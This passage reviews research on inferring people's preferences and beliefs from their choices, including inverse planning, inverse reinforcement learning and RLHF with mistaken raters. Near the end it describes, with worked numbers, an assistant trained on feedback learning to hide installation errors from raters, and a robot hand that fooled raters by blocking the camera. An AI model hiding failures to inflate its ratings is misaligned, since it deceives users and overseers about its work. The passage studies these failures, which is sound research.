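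O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 earlier experiments, along with 424 in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. In roughly 70–80% of them, the safer bet did better in choices than in valuations. But even under their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second differed from what stable preferences allow by more than chance could explain.

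They got a different answer when they linked each person's choices to that person's own valuations. Assuming that tastes and noise both follow bell curves, they rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People looked more cautious in their choices in about half the groups and in their valuations in the other half, so one standard adjustment couldn't correct the difference.

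These experiments concerned attitudes to risk when people knew the odds, but the problem also affects tests of stated beliefs. A low rate of best responses could come from people who answer and choose with different amounts of noise. Linking each person's reports to their own choices makes a test more powerful, as it did for O'Donoghue and colleagues. But if a person's reports and choices don't match, the researcher still has to decide whether the person used a different belief when choosing or the model of the noise was wrong.

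## How machine learning infers beliefs without asking

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tried to infer people's beliefs from their actions instead of asking for them. Their methods usually infer what the person wants at the same time. If such a method works, it finds the belief the person acted on, which isn't always the one they would report. But many combinations of wants and beliefs fit the same behaviour, so each method needs an assumption to choose between them.

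### Reasoning backwards from actions

Suppose someone walks to a noodle shop at lunchtime, finds it closed and goes to a café instead. They probably prefer noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Bayesian inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. The observer lists the possible combinations of preference and belief and gives each a starting probability, called a prior. A model of how people plan then gives the chance that someone with each combination would act as the person did. By Bayes' rule,

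P(preference, belief | actions) is proportional to P(preference, belief) × P(actions | preference, belief)

| Preference and belief | Prior | Chance of walking to the noodle shop | Probability after seeing the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers noodles, thinks the shop is open | 25% | 90% | 75% |
| Prefers noodles, knows it is closed | 25% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Prefers the café, thinks the shop is open | 25% | 10% | 8.3% |
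| Prefers the café, knows the shop is closed | 25% | 10% | 8.3% |

The probability that the person prefers noodles rises from 50% to 83%. An observer who assumed everyone knows which shops are open would learn nothing about the person's tastes, because someone who knew the shop was closed would be equally unlikely to walk there whatever food they preferred.

The answer depends on the prior. If the shop has been closed for months, the observer might give a 10% chance that the person thinks it is open. The probability that they prefer noodles is then only 64%. For the commuter who takes the road 73% of the time, the combinations of belief and dislike that fit this figure all make the choices equally likely, so the observer can only use the prior to choose between them.

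Chris Baker and colleagues (2017) used this kind of joint inference to model how people work out what others want, believe and can see. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier result from Baker's group that people who see someone act inefficiently tend to assume the person planned sensibly but was mistaken about their surroundings.

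Later researchers have often simplified the problem. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) lists every combination of goal and starting situation and updates the weight of each after every action, but assumes the person knows their surroundings perfectly. *MMToM-QA* (2024) tests whether AI systems can interpret the behaviour of people who may have false beliefs, such as someone who opens a container that doesn't hold what they want. Each question supplies either the person's goal or their belief and asks about the other, so a good score doesn't show that a system can infer both when given neither.

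### Ignorance and temptation

People who know all the facts may still act against their own plans. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, extended inverse planning to allow for both false beliefs and temptation. In their model, a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth 110 / 2 = $55 to them. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth 110 / 32 = $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth 100 / 31 = $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

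The model allows for two kinds of impatient people. A naive person doesn't foresee that they will change their mind, so they set off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, pass a donut shop and give in. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program receives a map and the routes someone took. It returns probabilities for what they like, which places they think are open, how impatient they are, whether they foresee temptation and how randomly they choose. It initially treats all values of these within set limits as equally likely. If someone takes the long route to the café, past a closed noodle shop, they may have been avoiding donuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

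Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the character had accurate information and had seen the character choose the café before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, two groups of 31 and 40 people weren't told what the character knew or had chosen before, and wrote their own explanations. For each route, their three leading explanations matched the program's. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

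In the third experiment, 50 people saw a character go to a donut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of people agreed. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the character preferred donuts. The comparison with people is weak evidence, because the 54% has a margin of error of seven points, which is compatible with an even split.

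Agreement with human observers also doesn't show that the inference is right, since observers can misjudge people too. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for future work.

### Learning how someone thinks the world works

An observer can infer someone's beliefs from a task with a known goal, as with the tennis players, and use them to interpret a task whose goal is unknown. Suppose the commuter also chooses the route for a courier, and cares only about how fast the parcel arrives. If they send the courier by road on 20% of mornings, the log-odds are −1.4. With the usual sensitivity of 0.1 per minute, they must expect the bridge to take 26 minutes, so they think the chance of a jam is 10%. Since they take the road on 73% of their own commutes, their dislike of the bridge is equivalent to 24 extra minutes of travel. If they instead send the courier by road on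 73% of mornings, they think the chance of a jam is 50% and don't dislike the bridge at all.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a general method of this kind for estimating a person's internal dynamics, meaning their beliefs about what each action will lead to. The observer records the person's actions in tasks with known rewards, and assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same and that they choose nearly optimally given those beliefs. The method then looks for the beliefs that would make the recorded actions most likely. It uses the soft Bellman equation from the boiler example, but here the rewards are known and the beliefs are unknown.

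If someone always tries to reach the same place, a belief that every action leads straight there would explain anything they do. The method therefore needs several tasks with different goals, which rule out this explanation. The researchers also tried assuming that people's beliefs differ from reality only in which button does what, and this helped when those beliefs were close to reality.

In simulations, the learned beliefs allowed an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm to recover accurate rewards from people who misunderstood their environment. An algorithm that assumed these people's beliefs were accurate failed. One that inferred rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than the method that first learned beliefs from known goals.

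Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Using the method, the researchers found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. A program then used this version to work out where each player was trying to go, and pressed the buttons that would take them there in the real game. Players landed successfully much more often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

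This is good evidence that the method can help people, but it doesn't establish what they believed. Someone with slow reactions might play as though the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues point out that people who know exactly how something works may still plan with a simplified version because the full one is too complicated. The program can help them land in either case, but telling them they have misjudged gravity would be useless if the real problem is their reactions.

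The study used models of players' beliefs with at most seven adjustable numbers, and its tests of learning rewards involved only simulated people. Reddy and colleagues mention related work by Anna Rafferty and colleagues, who inferred students' misunderstandings from how they played educational games and used those misunderstandings to personalise hints. This approach suits teaching because the teacher sets the goal.

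### Inferring wants and mistakes together

In everyday life, there may be no task with a known goal. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to infer both a person's preferences and their mistaken beliefs about a robot from how they rated its behaviour. In their example, an owner who doesn't know that a robot vacuum cleaner can't clean hardwood floors may give it a low rating for avoiding the living room, even though it did the best it could.

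The method assumes that a person imagines how the robot should behave, given what they want and what they think its actions lead to, and then rates its actual behaviour by how closely it matches what they imagined. The method starts with assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are likely, and adjusts both until they explain the ratings.

Gong and Zhang first tested the method on a simulated person who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a grid and stay away from another. The person mixed up the robot's commands for up and down in one test and had all four directions wrong in another. The table shows how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones, so lower numbers are better.

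| Method | Up and down mixed up | All four directions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| An older method for inferring rewards and beliefs, adapted to ratings | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming accurate beliefs | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, assuming accurate beliefs | 23.3 | 28.0 |

With up and down mixed up, the two methods that assumed accurate beliefs reached roughly the opposite of what the person wanted.

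The researchers then recruited people to rate a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, it can use an umbrella but might spill the coffee. Some people saw a humanoid robot and others saw one on wheels, with 12 usable responses for each. The humanoid was less likely to spill, but people thought it was more likely to. They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. The method correctly inferred both differences from the ratings, while the version that assumed accurate beliefs inferred that people cared less about keeping the humanoid dry.

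Before people saw the robot act, Gong and Zhang asked them how likely they thought a spill was and how much they minded the robot getting wet, then compared these answers with the method's. The groups were small, and the comparison shows only that the method got the direction of the differences right. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of rewards and beliefs can fit the same ratings, and that their method needs assumptions to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility results apply less directly here because the method fixes how people turn wants and beliefs into ratings, but that is also an assumption.

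### When uncertain decisions reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) showed in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that an observer can learn more about a person's preferences from decisions made under uncertainty than from decisions whose outcomes are certain, if the observer knows how likely the person thinks each outcome is.

Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating someone who isn't, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c, and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c), so treating is at least as good when q is at least c. A doctor whose threshold for treating is a 20% risk therefore has a c of 0.2, and thinks missing a heart attack is four times as bad as treating someone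 needlessly.

If every patient's risk were either 0 or 100%, all doctors would make the same decisions, whatever their value of c. An observer can learn c only from patients whose risk is close to the doctor's threshold. Laidlaw and Russell proved that the observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after seeing

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε) decisions

Here p measures how many patients have risks near the threshold. If risks are evenly spread between 0 and 100%, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, it takes about 740 decisions.

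The doctor doesn't have to use all the available information. If they consider only blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the same formula applies with risks based on those two measurements. An observer who doesn't know what the doctor ignored can still learn c if further conditions hold, but may need to see many more decisions.

In every case, the observer has to know how patients' symptoms relate to their real risk and assume that the doctor knows this too, which is a form of rational expectations. Suppose the doctor thinks patients with a real risk of 20% have a risk of 40%, and starts treating at that point. The doctor's c is then 0.4, so the doctor considers missing a heart attack only 1.5 times as bad as needless treatment, but the observer would still infer that the doctor considers it four times as bad.

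Laidlaw and Russell suggest using their method to test whether doctors apply the same c to patients with and without insurance. If doctors misjudge the risk for one group, their false belief could look like discrimination in this test.

### Right and wrong models of people

An observer who knows exactly how a person is irrational can learn more from that person than from a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this in all three of their test environments, for some kinds and amounts of irrationality.

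For example, suppose a student can revise for an exam, which will be worth 100 units later, or go to a party, which is worth between 10 and 60 units now. A student who gives the future full weight will always revise, so their choice reveals nothing more about the party's value. A student who gives it 30% weight will revise if the party is worth less than 30 and go out if it is worth more. If this second student goes out, an observer who wrongly thinks they give the future full weight will conclude that the party is worth more than 100.

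Chan and colleagues find their result encouraging because learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational. But the gain depends on having the right model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examined the effect of using a wrong one. Its simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, while the algorithm assumed they knew the true rate and made only random mistakes.

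Errors in the inferred rewards were small when people behaved much as the algorithm's model predicted, and grew as their behaviour diverged from those predictions. The size of the false belief predicted the error less well. A person can therefore be badly wrong about something without causing much error in the inferred rewards, if the mistake hardly changes what they do.

### People who are still learning

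Most of these methods assume that a person's beliefs stay the same while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who improve with experience, such as someone who finds out what kinds of film they like by trying them. The person learns how good each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

Their first model assumes only that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option eventually shrinks to zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by always assuming that the person's most recent choice is their favourite. But no method can guarantee that the observer learns anything about the other options. For example, someone who watches only thrillers may hate all other films or like them just as much.

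The second model assumes that people follow the logit rule, using estimates of each option's value that approach the truth over time. People then keep trying every option, and the more they like one, the more often they choose it. The researchers proved that an observer can recover all the preferences from these frequencies, not just the favourite. In a simple case, the average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so observing a hundred times as many choices cuts the error to about a tenth.

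The proof doesn't cover someone who stops learning too soon, such as a commuter who gives up on the bridge after two bad jams. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that real people may never estimate the values perfectly, though the second model requires that they eventually do.

Another approach limits how far people can fall short of the best possible result, without modelling their mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function under which each person falls short by no more than a stated amount.

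Suppose the bridge really jams on 10% of mornings, so it takes 26 minutes on average, and the road takes 40. One commuter always takes the road, and another with the same tastes always takes the bridge. If neither loses more than 10 minutes a day by choosing badly, their shared dislike of the bridge must be equivalent to between 4 and 24 minutes of extra travel. The first commuter might dislike it by only 4 minutes but think it jams half the time. An observer who assumed that nobody made mistakes would then wrongly conclude that the dislike was 14 minutes.

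Kim and colleagues proved that adding people never widens the range, and that the observer can sometimes get close to the right rewards even if nobody behaves nearly optimally. Their method also did better than existing ones in tests on a grid and in training language models. However, someone has to supply the limit on each person's losses. A limit that is too low can rule out the true rewards, and one that is too high may leave the range too wide to be useful.

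### What a question could replace or check

Each method relies on an assumption that the observer could test, at least partly, by asking.

| Method | Assumption | A question that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | How likely people are to hold each belief | "What was the percent chance that the noodle shop was open?" |
| Reddy and colleagues | Mistakes come from false beliefs, not slow reactions | "Where will the lander be in two seconds if you do nothing?" |
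| Gong and Zhang | Which mistaken beliefs about the robot are likely | "If the robot uses an umbrella, what is the percent chance that it will spill the coffee?" |
| Laidlaw and Russell | The doctor knows each patient's real risk | "What is the percent chance that this patient is having a heart attack?" |
| Chan and colleagues | The observer knows how the person is irrational | "If you don't revise, what is the percent chance that you will fail?" |
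| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | People's estimates approach the truth | "How much do you expect to enjoy this film?", asked again over time |
| Kim and colleagues | A limit on how much people lose through mistakes | "What is the percent chance that the bridge will jam?" |

The student's answer would help distinguish someone who cares little about the future from someone who expects to pass anyway. On the last question, a commuter who answers 50% when the true chance is 10% would be wrong about the average bridge time by 24 minutes. If they otherwise choose well, they can't lose more than that on average by taking the wrong route.

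An observer can use Bayes' rule to account for the chance that a person's answer about their beliefs is wrong. The observer multiplies the probability of each combination of preference and belief by the chance that someone with that belief would give that answer. In the noodle example, when the observer thought there was only a 10% chance that the person believed the shop was open, the walk raised the probability of a preference for noodles to 64%. If the person then says they thought it was open, and people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, that probability rises to 83%.

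## How raters' beliefs shape what an AI learns from feedback

A rater comparing two clips of a self-driving car has to work out what the car did in each. The clips usually stop before the journey ends, so the rater may also consider what the car would do next. The rater can be wrong about what the car did or what it would do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learning system receives only the rater's choice, so it has to assume a formula for how raters combine what they value with what they believe.

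### Four ways to score a clip

Most researchers use the logit rule here too. Each clip gets a score, and the log-odds of preferring one clip to another are k times the difference between their scores, where k is the rater's sensitivity. Researchers disagree about what goes into the score. In the table, as in the boiler example, r(s, a) is an action's immediate reward, Q(s, a) is its long-run worth and V(s) is the value of being in state s.

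| Formula | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | Σ r(s, a) |
| Regret | Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)], if the agent plays perfectly from then on |
| Reward plus estimate | Σ r(s, a) + V(last state), where V is the rater's own estimate |
| Imagined policy | Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)], if the agent carries on as the rater imagines |

Christiano and colleagues used summed reward in 2017, and it is still the most common choice. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed regret in 2022. Under their formula, a clip loses points whenever an action falls short of the best one available, so a flawless clip scores zero. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) added the rater's estimate of what comes after the clip. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) kept the form of the regret formula but replaced perfect play with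 the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the rater imagines. The difference Q − V is called the advantage of an action.

A small example adapted from Dandekar and colleagues shows how much the formulas can differ. An agent can take a safe step, which leads to no gain or loss, or a risky step, after which its next action wins or loses 10. Each clip shows only the first step, which carries no reward itself. Suppose k is 0.1 and the rater thinks the agent has a 30% chance of winning after the risky step. The risky step is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 to this rater.

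| Formula | Risky score minus safe score | Chance of preferring the risky clip |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0 − 0 = 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 − (−10) = 10 | 73% |
| Reward plus estimate | −4 − 0 = −4 | 40% |
| Imagined policy | −4 − 0 = −4 | 40% |

If the rater had put the chance of winning at 80%, the last two rows would change to 65%. The others would stay the same, because summed reward does not include future outcomes and regret is calculated as if the agent will win, as a perfect player would.

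The last two formulas agree here, but they treat luck differently. Suppose the risky step is a lottery with a 30% chance of winning, and the clip shows the agent winning. Reward plus estimate gives the clip the 10 points the agent won. The imagined-policy formula scores it 4 points below the safe step, because entering the lottery was a bad decision.

Some evidence suggests that raters look ahead. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare clips from a simple delivery game. Even without special training, people's choices tended to follow regret. But they had learned the rules of the game, and both clips in each pair began in the same place, so an accurate rater would have given the same answers using either regret or reward plus estimate. The result therefore doesn't show which formula people use.

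### Separating goals from expectations

A system that assumes the wrong formula can mistake a belief for a preference. The rater who prefers the risky clip 40% of the time does so because they doubt the agent's skill, but a system that assumes summed reward will infer that they dislike the risky step itself by 4 points. Suppose the system has correctly learned from other clips that winning is worth 10 and losing −10. If the agent improves until it wins 60% of the time, the risky step is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, but the system subtracts the 4 points, gets −2, and keeps avoiding the step because of an outdated doubt.

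Marklund and Van Roy estimate the rewards and the rater's expectations separately. When two clips end in the same state, the rater's estimate of what follows is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards in the clips. Choices between clips with different endings can then be used to infer the rater's estimates. This is easier than inferring goals from a person's actions alone, because a clip also shows how things turned out.

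In the main example, a rater wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and the robot loses one point per step. In one clip the robot takes a single step and ends at the left edge of a grid. In the other it takes two steps. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end may prefer the longer clip. Summed reward can't explain that choice, because the longer clip loses more points. But a rater who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, prefers the shorter clip. A system that correctly models the grid as not wrapping around, and assumes regret, will infer that this rater values the left edge for its own sake. If the system assumes reward plus estimate instead, it can attribute the choice to the rater's high expectations of what happens after the left edge.

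Marklund and Van Roy proved that this separation works under two assumptions. First, some reward function describes the rater's preferences between whole futures. Second, the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine that clip is part of. Under these assumptions, at least one combination of rewards and estimates fits all the rater's choices between clips. In any combination that fits, the rewards correctly describe the rater's preferences between whole futures, however mistaken the rater is about how the world works.

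They also worked out what happens when the system assumes a different formula from the one the rater uses. The table shows whether the system would learn rewards that match the rater's goals if it had unlimited comparisons.

| Rater's formula | System assumes summed reward | System assumes regret | System assumes reward plus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | Only if the rater understands the environment | Only if the rater understands the environment | Only if the rater understands the environment |
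| Reward plus estimate | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The result in the middle row also holds only if the system itself knows how the environment works. Reward plus estimate does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, partly because it includes summed reward as the special case in which all the estimates are zero. It does not correct the errors that arise when raters judge decisions by regret and have false beliefs about the environment.

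The evidence that the method works in practice comes from simulated raters whose beliefs the researchers chose. Two of them wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one thought the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, although the researchers made the task harder by removing every pair of clips with the same ending. Learning was even slower when the raters' estimates of the future were larger, and faster when all the clips ended in the same state.

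The theorem also assumes the rater believes that whatever a clip shows will stop mattering in the very long run. A clip in which the robot breaks permanently could violate this assumption. The formula gives each final state a single estimate, whichever clip led to it, but real raters may expect less after a clumsy clip than after a graceful one that ends in the same state. As a possible extension, Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling raters who learn about the environment from the clips.

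### How good the rater thinks the agent is

Dandekar and colleagues asked what raters should believe about the agent they are helping to train. Suppose a car can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, so a rater who assumes it does will prefer that road. A car that learns from this rater but sometimes swerves may drive off the cliff.

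The ideal belief here is the one that would lead raters, when comparing a fixed set of clips, to give the answers that produce the best trained agent. If raters could give unlimited, error-free answers and the agent could learn any behaviour, the ideal would be to assume perfect play. If the agent can learn only some behaviours, a different belief may be better.

Let δ be the gap between a rater's estimate of Q for one action in one state and the ideal estimate. Dandekar and colleagues proved that the trained agent's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most

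δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. In the worst case, the agent is always in the state that the rater misjudged and loses δ at every step, and δ + γδ + γ²δ + … adds up to δ / (1 − γ). If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the agent can lose at most 20. If the rater misjudges several actions, the largest error sets the limit. A tighter version takes account of how often the trained agent visits each state. If it spends only 5% of its discounted time in the misjudged state, the most it can lose is 1.

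The proof assumes that:

- each clip shows a single step, and raters compare a finite number of pairs
- raters always choose the clip with the higher score
- the agent stores a separate choice for each state and obeys every comparison

Dandekar and colleagues give a looser limit for raters who sometimes choose the lower-scoring clip. They give no limit for neural networks, in which a wrong answer about one state can change behaviour in others. They also don't propose calculating δ in practice, because nobody knows the ideal belief in advance.

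They tested the idea on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time, and training couldn't change that fraction. Each simulated rater had a belief about how often the agent acted randomly, which might or might not be correct. The table shows the trained agent's average score.

| Rate the rater believed | Real rate 0% | Real rate 10% | Real rate 30% | Real rate 50% |
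|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters with accurate beliefs about how often the agent acted at random produced the best agent when the real rate was 0%, 30% or 50%, though their lead at 30% was small. At 10%, their agent scored 1.47, while raters who thought the agent never acted at random produced one that scored 3.11. Scores also did not fall steadily as beliefs got further from the truth. When the agent never acted at random, raters who expected a rate of 50% did better than those who expected 30%. The clearest danger was too much confidence in an agent that often acted at random, because it learned to walk beside the cliffs and often fell off.

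How much harm a wrong belief about the agent does also depends on the training method. In both the proof and the grid experiment, the agent learned directly which actions raters preferred. Some other methods learn rewards and then plan with them, and these can correct a rater's low opinion of the agent. Take the rater who expects the agent to win 30% of the time after a risky step, and so imagines it playing safe. Under the imagined-policy formula, the risky step scores −4, a win after it scores 10 − (−4) = 14, and a loss scores −10 − (−4) = −6. An agent that copies the preferred opening step will play safe. But suppose a system uses these scores as rewards and knows that the agent now wins 60% of the time. It will value the risky step at

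−4 + 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × (−6) = 2

which is correct. The rater's doubt lowers the score of the opening step, and the next step's score makes up for it exactly. This is the reward shaping that turned the worrier into the snob in the boiler example. Marklund and Van Roy proved a general version, which holds only if the rater understands how the environment works. By this reasoning, a false belief about the road is a more stubborn problem than a false belief about the driver.

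### Changing raters' beliefs with a video

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's ratings depend on what they think of the agent. They showed one group a video of a simulated car that obeyed the law, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car safely. Another group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that could end badly if done imperfectly, and the other showed more cautious driving.

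The researchers collected data from 259 people. They kept the 146 who passed attention checks, then randomly dropped a few to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those the person felt extremely confident about.

People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was more likely to be the more cautious rater than the person who saw the safe video, by about 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the safe one). The study therefore shows that opposite videos can make people's ratings differ, but not that either video alone changes ratings from what they would otherwise be.

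Dandekar and colleagues used only very confident answers because unsure answers in online surveys often come from people who aren't paying attention. This makes the result harder to interpret. A video might change which questions people feel sure about, and then the groups' averages would cover different kinds of clips.

The experiment manipulated beliefs but hardly measured them. After the videos, people wrote about which skills the car should learn, and the language model GPT-4 scored their comments for how safe they made the car sound. Comments from people who had seen the crash scored lower. This suggests that the video changed their opinion of the car, but it doesn't show how likely they thought an accident was. A crash video might also make people care more about safety, which would be a change in preference. Asking them for the percent chance of an accident could have helped separate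 the two explanations. The researchers also didn't train a car on the answers, so the study can't show that better-informed raters would have produced a better driver.

### When raters misjudge what happened

A rater can also be wrong about what is in the clip. The main example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an AI assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message, so a user who sees no errors can't tell whether the installation worked.

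Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth 0. Hiding an error lowers the value by 1 because it makes the problem harder to fix. A long log that proves the installation worked also lowers it by 1, because somebody has to read it. A rater who sees a short log with no errors thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure. They value that log at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8.

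| What happened | What the rater sees | Real value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked, with a short log | No errors | 10 | 7.8 |
| It worked, with a long log | Proof that it worked | 9 | 9 |
| It failed, and the error is visible | An error | 0 | 0 |
| It failed, and the error is hidden | No errors | −1 | 7.8 |

Standard RLHF learns the numbers in the last column because raters' choices reflect them. An assistant trained on them will hide its errors, which raises its score after a failure from 0 to 7.8. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best possible agent. The assistant will also write a long log whenever it succeeds, because that scores 9 instead of 7.8. They call this overjustification, where the agent accepts a worse real outcome to stop raters underestimating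 it. They proved that if what happened fully determines what raters see, an agent that is best by raters' judgments but not in reality must show at least one of these faults.

This can happen without the assistant intending any deception, because training reinforces whatever raters score highly. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. If half of all installations failed and raters knew that the assistant hid every error, they would value a clean log at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, which is the correct average. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic.

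They also asked what a system could learn if it knew raters' beliefs and took them into account. They put the beliefs in a matrix with a row for each view a rater might see and a column for each sequence of events that might have happened. Each entry is the probability the rater gives to that sequence after seeing that view. Multiplying the matrix by the real values of the sequences gives the values raters assign to the views, and the system tries to recover the real values from these.

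It may not be able to. In the example, the rating of 7.8 for a clean log gives only one equation:

0.8 × (value of a quiet success) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = 7.8

The real values of 10 and −1 fit the feedback, but so does 7.8 for both, which would make hiding a failure as good as succeeding. The commuter example had the same problem, but here the system can't identify the preference even though it knows the belief. Lang and colleagues proved that comparisons determine the value of each sequence only up to a constant and an ambiguity of this kind, which can be large enough to make the resulting agent arbitrarily bad.

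The system can resolve the ambiguity if it knows more about how values are built up. For example, if it knows that a long log lowers the value by 1 and makes no other difference, it can infer from the long log's rating of 9 that a quiet success is worth 10. The equation then gives −1 for a hidden failure. In small simulated tests, Lang and colleagues found that modelling what raters could see improved the trained agent. However, they supplied the belief matrix themselves, which real developers could not do.

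### Crediting what the rater thought they saw

In an experiment at OpenAI in 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, and some raters mistook this for a grasp and approved. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that this approval is useful if the system accounts for what the raters believed. It shows that they want the ball grasped, not that they want the hand to stop in front of it.

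People don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Their matrix has a row for each clip and a column for each feature, and each entry is how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. A clip's rating is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values the feature. For example:

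| Clip | Believed: ball grasped | Believed: hand near ball | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand between the camera and the ball | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Hand visibly beside the ball | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The clip of the hand beside the ball was rated 1, so being near the ball is worth 1. The clip in which the hand only seemed to grasp the ball was rated 10, so grasping must be worth the other 9. That clip was really worth 1, because the hand was only near the ball. A system that used the true features instead of the rater's beliefs would record two clips of a hand near a ball, with ratings of 10 and 1. It would probably settle on about 5.5 for being near the ball and learn nothing about grasping it.

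From the rating of 10 alone, the system could infer what the two features are worth together but not separately. In general, it cannot distinguish between sets of values that would produce the same ratings. Lang and Forré give the example of a programmer who rates pieces of code and never notices a security flaw. The column for flaws then contains only zeros, so the ratings fit any value for flaws. A system could even infer that flaws are desirable. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the programmer notices solves this, even if they still miss the flaw in another piece.

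Lang and Forré proved that the system can recover the value of every possible behaviour if each one's true features are a weighted sum of rows in the matrix. Raters can therefore make mistakes, as long as the system has correct information about which mistakes they make and the raters notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. Outside knowledge can make up for missing ratings. In another of their examples, a child's ratings of four stories reveal how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three ratings would be enough if the system were also told that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

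Nobody has a list of all the features that people care about, let alone a matrix of what they believe about each one. Lang and Forré therefore propose using a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model like those behind chatbots. They hope its internal activity already contains these features in a form that simple weighted sums can extract. Research that has found human concepts inside such models provides some evidence for this.

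The developers would run the model on what the rater saw and fit weights that predict the ratings from the model's internal activity. They would then run the model on the full record of what the AI did and apply the same weights to estimate the behaviour's actual value.

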